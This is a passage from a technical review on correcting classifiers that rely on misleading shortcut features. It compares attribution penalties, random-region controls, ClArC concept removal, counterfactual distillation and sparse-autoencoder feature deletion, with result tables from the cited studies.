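In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues took images that the original network had misclassified and covered the pixels that seemed to correspond to a deleted phrase. They covered the centres of seven sword lilies and parts of four aircraft. They covered a grey feature on some birds with a white patch so that the patch wouldn't resemble the feature. They report that covering the pixels generally corrected the error or made the network more confident in the right class.

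This is better causal evidence than an explanation alone, because the researchers intervened and observed what the network did. It supports the claim that something in the covered region contributed to those errors. It doesn't show that the named concept was responsible, because a patch over the middle of a flower hides its colour, texture and shape as well as its spadix (a fleshy spike of tiny flowers).

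Testing only misclassified images also favours the hypothesis. Accuracy on these images starts at 0%, so a disturbance can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the image might have corrected some of the same errors, so the experiment needed such patches as controls. It also needed images that the network had classified correctly, to show whether the covered feature was useful in other cases.

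Even a perfect version of this test would check only what was wrong with the original network, not whether the edit fixed it. To test the edit, one could cover the same pixels before and after distillation and compare how much the network's answers change. If the edit reduced the network's dependence on those pixels, covering them should change its answers less after distillation. One could also add the feature to other images, which a corrected network should no longer mistake for the false class.

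### Does distillation pass on reasons?

The edit reaches the student network only through the teacher's answers. If the lesion and the hospital tag from the earlier X-ray example always appeared together in the validation set, a teacher that uses only the lesion would give the same answers as a student that uses only the tag, so training on those answers would not correct the student.

Students often don't match their teachers closely, even though real validation sets contain some images that separate the two rules and a teacher's probabilities carry more information than its final answer. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that modern students could give very different predictions from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. In self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same design, the student can become more accurate while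 failing to copy the teacher. Adding artificially generated images to the distillation data for CIFAR-100 made students agree with the teacher more but lowered their test accuracy.

This is a plausible explanation for the 52 flower repairs that contradicted the teacher, but it is only an analogy, because CBM-HNMU continues to train an existing network with very small steps and these experiments used other training procedures. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports only a weak correlation in language models between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance.

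However, distillation can pass on some of a teacher's weaknesses without making the student more accurate. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examined students that were no more accurate than one trained without a teacher. Images designed to fool the teacher still fooled these students more often than they fooled the independent one. A concept edit could similarly pass into a network without improving its test score, so a small gain doesn't prove that little has changed inside the network.

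Distillation can also train the student to match the teacher's explanations. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) does this by adding a penalty when the two differ. The resulting students agreed with their teachers more than students trained on outputs alone, and were more accurate, including on images unlike the training data. CBM-HNMU uses outputs alone, so its final training step doesn't specifically reward the network for using the teacher's concepts.

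### Writing to the weights directly

A more recent approach skips the concept model and the distillation. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) had language models directly change the weights of image classifiers. For each task, the language model had access to the classifier's responses to a few images that needed a new answer and 64 whose answers should stay the same, but not to the images themselves. It could inspect and overwrite weights, but it could not train the classifier.

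Let μ_S be the average representation of the images that need a new answer, μ_R the average for the reference images, and d the direction from μ_R to μ_S. Most of the edits added a multiple of d, or a sparse version of it, to the weights of the desired class and subtracted it from those of the old class. This shifts predictions towards the new answer for images whose representations point along d. GPT-6 Astra changed the final layer's weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 296 of 308, and both rarely changed the earlier layers. The edits therefore mostly change how the network uses its representation rather than the representation itself.

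Ropinski and Kranz report results that CBM-HNMU's evaluation leaves out. They measure an edit's success on new images and subtract its side effects. For error corrections, the side effects are the share of previously correct images outside the target group that become wrong. On ordinary networks, this net score (1 is perfect) averaged 0.63 for Astra and 0.60 for Opus. Special training that rehearsed such edits raised the averages to 0.74 and 0.72. On one task, correcting a confusion between two classes, the scores rose from 0.46 and 0.44 to 0.79 and 0.74.

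The edits lowered accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 points, regardless of how the network had been trained. CBM-HNMU raised overall accuracy, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Success on new images shows that an edit does more than memorise its examples, but doesn't establish that it picked out the intended concept. If all five example photographs of a bird species show water in the background, the direction d will contain water as well as the bird, and the edit may work on new photographs because they also show water. Testing this would require showing the edited network the same species on land and other birds on water.

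## Does training a model on the right explanations give it the right reasons?

Distillation usually scores a network only on its outputs, but developers can also add a penalty to the training objective for attributions that fall on something people consider irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, argue that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, making them match expert knowledge should bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge. However, the explanations may not be faithful, since Heo and colleagues used the same kind of loss to produce misleading saliency maps.

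### Penalising the wrong attributions

In this method, a person marks the irrelevant parts of training images. Let Aₙd be 1 if the person has marked pixel d of image n, and 0 otherwise. The network then trains to minimise

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here xₙd is the pixel's value, ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The first term rewards right answers. The second grows when the log-probabilities respond to marked pixels, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. The penalty shrinks wrong attributions but isn't designed to enlarge right ones, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

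Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares. This is good evidence of a correction because it comes from the network's answers on images where the shade no longer predicts the digit, not from its attributions.

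They also got the same recovery without marking anything by hand. They trained one network, automatically marked the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained a second network to avoid those pixels. Nobody had to identify the square as the problem, although someone would still have to choose between the two networks.

If A is 1 everywhere, the penalty discourages strong responses to any pixel. Ross and colleagues note that this alone can improve performance on new data. It is a form of regularisation, meaning any change to training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation could therefore explain gains from this kind of training. The penalty may help regardless of the explanations' content, much as random deletions helped in CBM-HNMU.

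### Correcting the concepts in an explanation

A mask can mark a place in an image but not a property of what is there. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates this with computer-generated scenes. Scenes of one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. A saliency map that highlights the cube looks right whether the network uses the cube's shape or its colour, and a mask over the cube can't specify which it should use.

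The model first turns the picture into a table listing each object's size, shape, material and colour. A second stage predicts the class from the table. Each entry in the table gets an attribution, and training penalises the squared difference between these attributions and the correct ones.

With three classes, training an ordinary network on masks of the relevant objects raised its test accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%, while correcting the concepts raised the two-stage model's accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3%. With seven classes, the masks raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, and correcting the concepts raised the two-stage model's accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0%.

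The "user" in these experiments was a program that supplied the true rule for each class, so the model in effect received the definitions it was supposed to learn. The experiments also compared this feedback with no feedback, not with wrong feedback, so they don't measure how much of the gain is due to regularisation.

Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule for all images, which was that the model should never use the colour grey. Accuracy on the class with the grey cubes rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes count equally, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Results varied a lot between runs, but the rule seems to have made the model worse at classes it already classified well.

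### Random regions that helped as much as human ones

The clearest case of regularisation comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Such models can often do well without using the picture, for example by favouring "no" when it is the more common answer in the training data. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut because "no" is more common than "yes" in its training set but less common in its test set.

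Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to make models rely on the right parts of the picture. HINT ranks regions by how strongly the right answer's score responds to them, and penalises the model when this ranking differs from one based on human attention. SCR penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does. It also penalises the model if the region that most supports the right answer supports a wrong answer even more.

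Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. To make the regions irrelevant, they reversed the human scores, so the least important region became the most important. To make them random, they drew random scores between 0 and 1, either once or again in each pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy.

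| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, drawn once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

They then tried a penalty that doesn't use regions at all:

loss = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of scores for all possible answers, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures how far the scores are from their targets. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the right answer's. Applying this term to 1% of the training questions raised accuracy to 48.9%.

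Statistical tests found no significant difference between any two kinds of region (every p-value was at least 0.3), while all of them differed clearly from the original model. A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, but the differences between kinds of region were at most 0.2 points, compared with a gain of 8 or 9 points over the original model.

Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on a question. Models trained on human regions matched those trained on other regions on 89% to 92% of questions, and matched the original model on 84% to 86%. They take this as a sign that the different versions work in much the same way. This agreement is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because the gap in accuracy alone limits the match with the original model to about 92%. Models trained on the two kinds of random regions matched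 each other on 97% of questions, so the human regions did have some effect on which questions the model got right.

Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR when both methods used human regions. On a related dataset with the same mix of answers in training and test, both methods reduced test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the methods weaken what the model has learned about which answers are common, which helps when the common answers change between training and test but hurts when they don't.

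The breakdown by question type supports this. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and 70.3% with SCR. On questions about numbers, it went from 12.0% to 13.8% with HINT and 11.5% with SCR, and on the remaining questions, from 47.2% to 47.5% with HINT and 48.0% with SCR. Weakening a preference for "no" is like adding a constant to the toy classifier's score.

Although the totals were similar, SCR did better with random regions than with human ones on yes-or-no questions (74.7% compared with 70.3%) but worse on the remaining questions (45.1% compared with 48.0%). Human regions may therefore have helped a little on questions where a general preference for one answer was less useful.

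The human regions also improved the attributions. With HINT, the rank correlation between the model's attributions and human attention rose from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for random regions and roughly zero for irrelevant ones. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, more than with the other kinds of region. The evidence for SCR is mixed, though, because irrelevant regions gave a higher rank correlation than human ones. Training on human explanations therefore made the model's explanations somewhat more like human ones, but accuracy barely depended on whether the regions came from humans. Someone who saw only the better explanations and the higher accuracy could conclude that the explanations had caused the gain in accuracy.

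### Was the test fair?

Random controls don't always do so well. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to match the marked attributions, ignore unimportant regions, answer correctly from the important regions alone, and be uncertain when given only unimportant ones. On computer-generated scenes with a changed mix of answers, this raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. Training with random regions lowered it to 33.3%.

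The content of the explanations clearly mattered here, but comparing against the random control overstates how much. That control trains the model to be uncertain about regions that may contain the answer, which is likely to hurt its performance. A fairer baseline is a model trained on pictures with random regions hidden, which needs no explanations and reached 39.1%. The model trained on the real explanations scored 4.7 points higher than this baseline, but HINT and SCR did not reliably beat it.

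Higher accuracy didn't require explanations that were more like people's, either. The rank correlation between the model's attributions and the regions people had marked fell from 0.29 in the original model to 0.23 in the most accurate one. Ying and colleagues found that agreement with human explanations went with correct answers only when the model's explanations were also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when its explanation agreed best with people's and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement made essentially no difference.

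Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, raise a more basic objection to the earlier tests. These models receive a list of objects from an object detector instead of the picture itself, and the detector can miss things. If it misses a cow, no penalty can train a model to use the cow when answering a question about it. In their main dataset, only 30% of the training questions and about 26% of the test questions came with all the relevant information. The usual method, which identifies relevant objects by their position, also marked many neighbouring objects. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 also matched in content.

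Reich and Schultz therefore gave the models written-out features for each object, such as its name and attributes, and added whatever was missing from the training data. They marked only objects that matched in content. The table shows accuracy on test questions with complete information and a changed mix of answers. AttAlign, a simple method, matches the weights a model places on objects to the marked regions.

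| Method | Usual training data | Repaired training data |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 55.92% | 62.54% |
| HINT | 54.83% | 64.17% |
| SCR | 56.13% | 64.34% |
| AttAlign | 55.25% | 66.17% |
| VisFIS | 57.60% | 68.84% |

With the usual data, two of the four methods did worse than using no explanations. With the repaired data, all four did better, by 1.6 to 6.3 points. The earlier tests did underestimate these methods. (Repairing the data was itself worth 6.6 points, slightly more than the best method added.)

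But the experiment has no control with random regions, so it can't show that HINT's and SCR's gains of less than two points come from better reasons. Marking objects by position only serves as a partial control, and VisFIS reached 66.40% on the repaired data that way. More accurate explanations added another 2.4 points, but the less accurate ones already gave most of the gain.

The benefit also depended on the model and the dataset. In a more powerful model, VisFIS added 2.8 points and SCR added 0.1, while HINT subtracted 2.2. On a dataset of questions with recorded human attention, the methods brought no consistent benefit. VisFIS raised the share of answers that relied on relevant objects from 8.4% to 18.7%, by Reich and Schultz's measure, but accuracy rose only from 28.56% to 28.62%. Reich and Schultz caution that this dataset describes the objects in its pictures much less fully, which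 makes a proper test difficult.

### Newer controls

The problem persists in work from 2025 and 2026, though real explanations often do better than random ones.

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) penalise an image classifier when the regions that best support its answer lie outside a mask of the object. Two controls used the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds during training. Across six combinations of network and dataset, average accuracy was 68.6% with the penalty and 67.6% and 67.4% with the controls. The penalty beat both controls in three of the six. The controls show that the masks alone don't explain the whole gain, but testing for a regularisation effect would require random masks.

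The largest improvement over ordinary training, from 41.2% to 55.9%, did not depend on attributions, since the controls reached 56.3% and 55.9%. In another of the six combinations, two older methods raised the overlap between attributions and masks from 87% to 91%, but accuracy fell from 79% to about 70%. Chen and colleagues say that such overlap doesn't show what a network relies on.

Human explanations can still be useful in practice. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) reports that models trained without human saliency maps needed 2.4 times as much data to match those trained with them at detecting fake irises, and 6.1 times as much for chest X-rays. This comparison shows how much extra data the maps can replace, but not whether the benefit comes from their content or from the effect of the penalty.

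Experiments on language models come closer to providing the missing control, although they mostly use machine-written explanations. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a model to rate how natural conversations sound. Its average squared error across six datasets was about 0.0180 when trained on ratings alone and 0.0125 when explanations were added. Replacing each explanation with random words drawn from all the explanations gave an error of 0.0160, so meaningless text provided about a third of the benefit. Random dictionary words helped little, which suggests that the explanations' vocabulary was useful even when the words didn't form sentences.

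*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find paths through mazes, using step-by-step records from a search algorithm. Models trained on records taken at random from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the right records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared training with correct reasoning steps, incorrect steps and no steps on three sets of questions. Incorrect steps gave the best answers on one set, correct steps on another, and no steps on the third.

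## Does removing a misleading concept stop the model from relying on it?

A developer who knows which concept misleads a model can edit the model to target that concept alone, instead of marking what a good explanation should contain. Researchers usually test these edits on new data in which the concept is no longer correlated with the label. These tests provide the most direct evidence so far that an edit can correct a model's reasoning, although they rarely include a control edit.

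### Taking a direction out of the representation

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* takes its name from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its examiner's body language. The paper calls its methods Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The projective version, P-ClArC, starts from a vector v of length one that stands for the misleading concept at some layer. It inserts a step after that layer, which replaces each representation a with

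a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where z is the average representation of examples without the concept. The step deletes whatever a contains along v and puts in the amount that is typical when the concept is absent. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

The toy classifier with the added constant, 2L + 3T − 1.5, shows how this works. It is right about every patient without a tag but diagnoses the disease in healthy patients who have one. We represent each patient as (L, T) and compute v and z from healthy patients only. Those with a tag are at (0, 1) and those without are at (0, 0), so v = (0, 1) and z = (0, 0). A healthy patient with a tag moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and the score falls from 1.5 to −1.5. A sick patient with a tag moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the score of 0.5 gives the right diagnosis. The classifier is now correct for everyone without retraining.

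The augmentative version, A-ClArC, sets z to the average of examples that have the concept, so it gives every patient a tag. The score becomes 2L + 1.5, and the classifier diagnoses everyone with the disease until further training resets the constant. Since every patient now has the tag, it can't help tell them apart, and the classifier has to learn a different cue during that training.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed a third version, RR-ClArC, which leaves the representation alone and changes how the later layers respond to it. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

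λ(∇h(a) · v)²

Here h is the rest of the network and λ is the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the concept sensitivity defined by Kim and colleagues, so this is Ross and colleagues' penalty applied to a concept instead of marked pixels. It can also apply to one class at a time. In one test, the misleading cue was a timestamp on photographs of tench, a fish. Removing the timestamp cue for all classes made the network worse at recognising things like digital clocks, but penalising it only for "tench" did not.

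To measure how much a model relies on a misleading cue, Dreyer and colleagues added one to training images of a single class and later to every image in a test set. The cue was extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible pattern in photographs of skin lesions, and a timestamp in everyday photographs. The table gives one network's accuracy in percent on clean images and on images with the cue.

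| Method | Hand X-rays | Skin lesions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 |

All versions had ten rounds of further training, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. On hand X-rays, the cue lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 29 points and the RR-ClArC network's by about one, so the correction was nearly complete for this cue.

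On skin lesions, adding the cue still lowered the RR-ClArC network's performance by 17 points. Some of this drop may come from damage to the image, since doing so overwrites part of each pixel's value. But the network's TCAV score for the cue was 0.49, close to the 0.5 that Dreyer and colleagues expect of a network that ignores it. Someone who checked only the sensitivity that the training penalised would have concluded that the network ignored the cue.

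### When the vector is wrong

All three methods depend on v, and v can easily include something besides the misleading concept. If we compute v from all 1,000 toy patients instead of only the healthy ones, the average patient with a tag is at (0.95, 1) and the average patient without one is at (0.05, 0). The difference, (0.9, 1), points almost as much towards the lesion as towards the tag.

We can apply P-ClArC with this vector, scaled to length one, to the perfect rule 2L − 1, which ignores the tag. A patient with a lesion and no tag moves to about (0.57, −0.47), and the score stays just above zero. A patient with both a lesion and a tag moves to about (0.08, −0.02), and the answer changes to "healthy". Accuracy falls from 100% to 52.5%. The edit was meant to remove the tag's influence, but it makes the tag decide the diagnosis of every patient with a lesion.

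Using examples from a single class avoids this mistake, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on other features even when the concept's own feature is enough to identify it perfectly. They assume the probe is trained to separate the classes with the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose a model represents each biography by a profession number and a gender number, and the examples are at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The sign of the gender number identifies every person's gender, with the nearest examples 1 unit from the boundary. The sign of the two numbers' sum also identifies every person's gender, with the nearest examples 1.41 units away. The probe therefore uses the sum, and projecting out its vector damages the information about profession while leaving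 some of the information about gender.

Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data where a concept never varied, so the classifiers didn't use it, and then tested what happened when they removed it. A sound method should leave such a classifier unchanged. They used a common method that repeatedly trains a probe for the concept and projects out the probe's vector. One classifier detected number words in sentences, and the concept to remove was sentence length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Stopping at the first drop in accuracy didn't help. In one case, after removal stopped there, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before the removal.

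This also undermines a popular test of whether a model relies on a concept, in which researchers remove the concept and check whether accuracy drops. Here accuracy dropped even though the classifier had never used the concept.

When researchers can add the cue to an image themselves, they can check the vector directly by comparing it with how the representation moves. Dreyer and colleagues did this for several vectors. One vector, the difference between the average representations with and without the cue, had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average movement (1 means the same direction). Vectors from ordinary probes scored below 0.6, even though heatmaps of the planted cues looked sensible for both kinds.

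Even with the better vectors, P-ClArC sometimes severely harmed performance. One network's accuracy on clean skin images fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. A direction that accurately represents the cue can also carry information the network needs for its task.

A good concept vector may also cover only part of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that many regions of an X-ray reveal the hospital, so a network could represent the printed tag along one direction and the hospital's typical grey tones along another. If only the tag direction were projected out, the network could still identify the hospital from the grey tones.

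Further training can also bring the concept back. If the layers before the edit keep learning, they may start to represent the concept along a new direction that the projection misses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* therefore argues that these layers must stay frozen, though the study did not test this claim.

### Adding the missing cases

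Another approach changes the training data. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) began with a network that classified follicles in images of rat ovaries. A "growing" follicle has more layers of cells than a "primordial" one and is usually larger. Heatmaps didn't reveal what the network relied on. The researchers then used a generative model to alter pictures of primordial follicles until the network classified them as "growing". The altered follicles were larger but had no additional layers of cells, so the network seemed to rely on size.

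Their method, CFKD, turns such pictures into training data.

1. A generative model alters each training image until the classifier gives the other answer.

2. A teacher, such as a pathologist, judges whether the altered image really belongs to the other class.

3. If it doesn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.

4. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can start again.

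The original toy rule, 2L + 3T − 2.5, shows why this helps. For a healthy patient without a tag, adding a lesion raises the score only to −0.5, while adding a tag raises it to 0.5, so the altered X-ray gets a tag. A doctor says that the patient is still healthy, and the training data then include a healthy patient with a tag, the kind of case they lacked. The doctor doesn't need to know that the tag is misleading, or even notice it.

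In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, a later version of the work, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) compared CFKD with a method that uses the same generative model to alter training images but doesn't take the classifier's weaknesses into account. This is a useful control because any gain from extra artificial images should appear with both methods. They report that CFKD did better than the alternatives.

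### Nine tests with very little data

The fullest comparison of these methods is the reproducibility study, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, from April 2026. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD. The study covers five datasets:

- Squares: the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the misleading concept is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: the task is to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the misleading concept is how opaque a watermark is.
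- Blond: the task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading concept is gender.
- Tissue: the task is to find breast cancer in tissue samples, and the misleading concept is the colour cast of each hospital's images.
- Follicles: the task is the one from the first CFKD paper, and the misleading concept is size.

Delzer and Bender cut each of the first four datasets down to two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the misleading concept matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, only one class has this imbalance and the other is evenly split. Each minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. They kept Follicles at its original 1,507 images, with its natural imbalance.

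They compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with two methods that use no explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced set, and Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does worst. All except CFKD require information about which images have the misleading concept. The table shows results with this information provided. In each cell, the first number is the average accuracy over the four groups and the second is the accuracy for the worst group, in percent. The last row averages the nine tests.

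| Dataset | Unedited | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
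| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
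| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally did better and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine tests, but its lead over RR-ClArC was much smaller in worst-group accuracy. P-ClArC was no better than Group DRO by that measure.

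The best evidence comes from Squares, whose images vary in so few ways that the researchers could chart the network's answer for every combination of square and background brightness. On the symmetric version, the answer depended almost entirely on the background before CFKD and almost entirely on the square afterward. This is about as close as possible to testing every input, and it shows that CFKD corrected the network's rule as well as improving its score.

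The other results are less complete. On the symmetric version of Smiling, even CFKD was right only 51.2% of the time in its worst group, which is about chance. The small training set, rather than the watermark, may explain part of the shortfall. On the asymmetric tissue data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered images but couldn't explain the drop because they lacked the pathology expertise to judge them.

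Developers rarely know which images contain the misleading concept, so Delzer and Bender also inferred this with SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. They outlined the groups by hand. The resulting labels were usable in only five of the nine tests. For symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images assigned to one minority group belonged there. On other data, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar or by background colour instead of the intended concept.

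| Dataset, with inferred labels | Unedited | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
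| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

RR-ClArC's results declined most, and on Follicles it left the network worse than before by both measures. Some scores rose with the inferred labels, probably more because of luck than because of the labels. The researchers chose among many settings by accuracy on validation data with only two images per minority group, and a bad setting can easily classify both correctly. With the true labels on Follicles, a different kind of vector would have raised P-ClArC's average accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but validation accuracy led the researchers to choose the worse one.

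CFKD doesn't need these labels, but it had help from a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that such a teacher is unsuitable for real use, because anyone with balanced data should train the classifier on them directly. They do report that human feedback gave comparable results in one experiment. DFR was at a disadvantage because it works best with images that the network hasn't seen, but in most tests it got 32 training images that the network already classified almost perfectly.

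The study also has no control in which P-ClArC or RR-ClArC targets a random direction. Accuracy on changed data can't replace this control, since in visual question answering, random regions raised it as much as human ones did. DFR and Group DRO are a partial substitute, because they retrain the same network without a concept vector. They raised average accuracy by 4 and 7 points, compared with 11 for P-ClArC, 14 for RR-ClArC and 19 for CFKD. The difference probably reflects a benefit from targeting the concept, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

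### Letting people choose what to delete

The ClArC methods require someone to name the misleading concept in advance. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead show people what a text classifier uses and let them delete whatever seems irrelevant. Their method, SHIFT, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

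Each vᵢ is a direction that represents a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active in text x, which is zero for most features. The term b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is what the features don't capture. For each feature, SHIFT estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if fᵢ(x) were zero. A person then looks at texts that activate the most influential features and decides which of those features are irrelevant to the task.

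Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as they matched profession. SHIFT found 67 influential features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words, and set them to zero. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation.

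| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features deleted using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining makes this large correction more convincing. It used the same male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could have gone back to relying on gender if enough information about gender had remained in the other features or in ε(x). Instead, the classifier's worst-group accuracy rose almost to that of one trained on balanced data.

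However, deleting 55 of 67 influential features is a drastic edit, and the experiment had no control that deleted 55 at random. The researchers also knew that gender was the shortcut when they judged the features, so the experiment doesn't really test SHIFT's proposed use, which is to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance.

Later studies measure how much of the possible improvement a deletion achieves:

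S = (A_deleted − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

Each A is an accuracy at predicting profession, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this score to compare autoencoders. By the same formula, Marks and colleagues' deletion scores 0.86 before retraining and 1.00 after.

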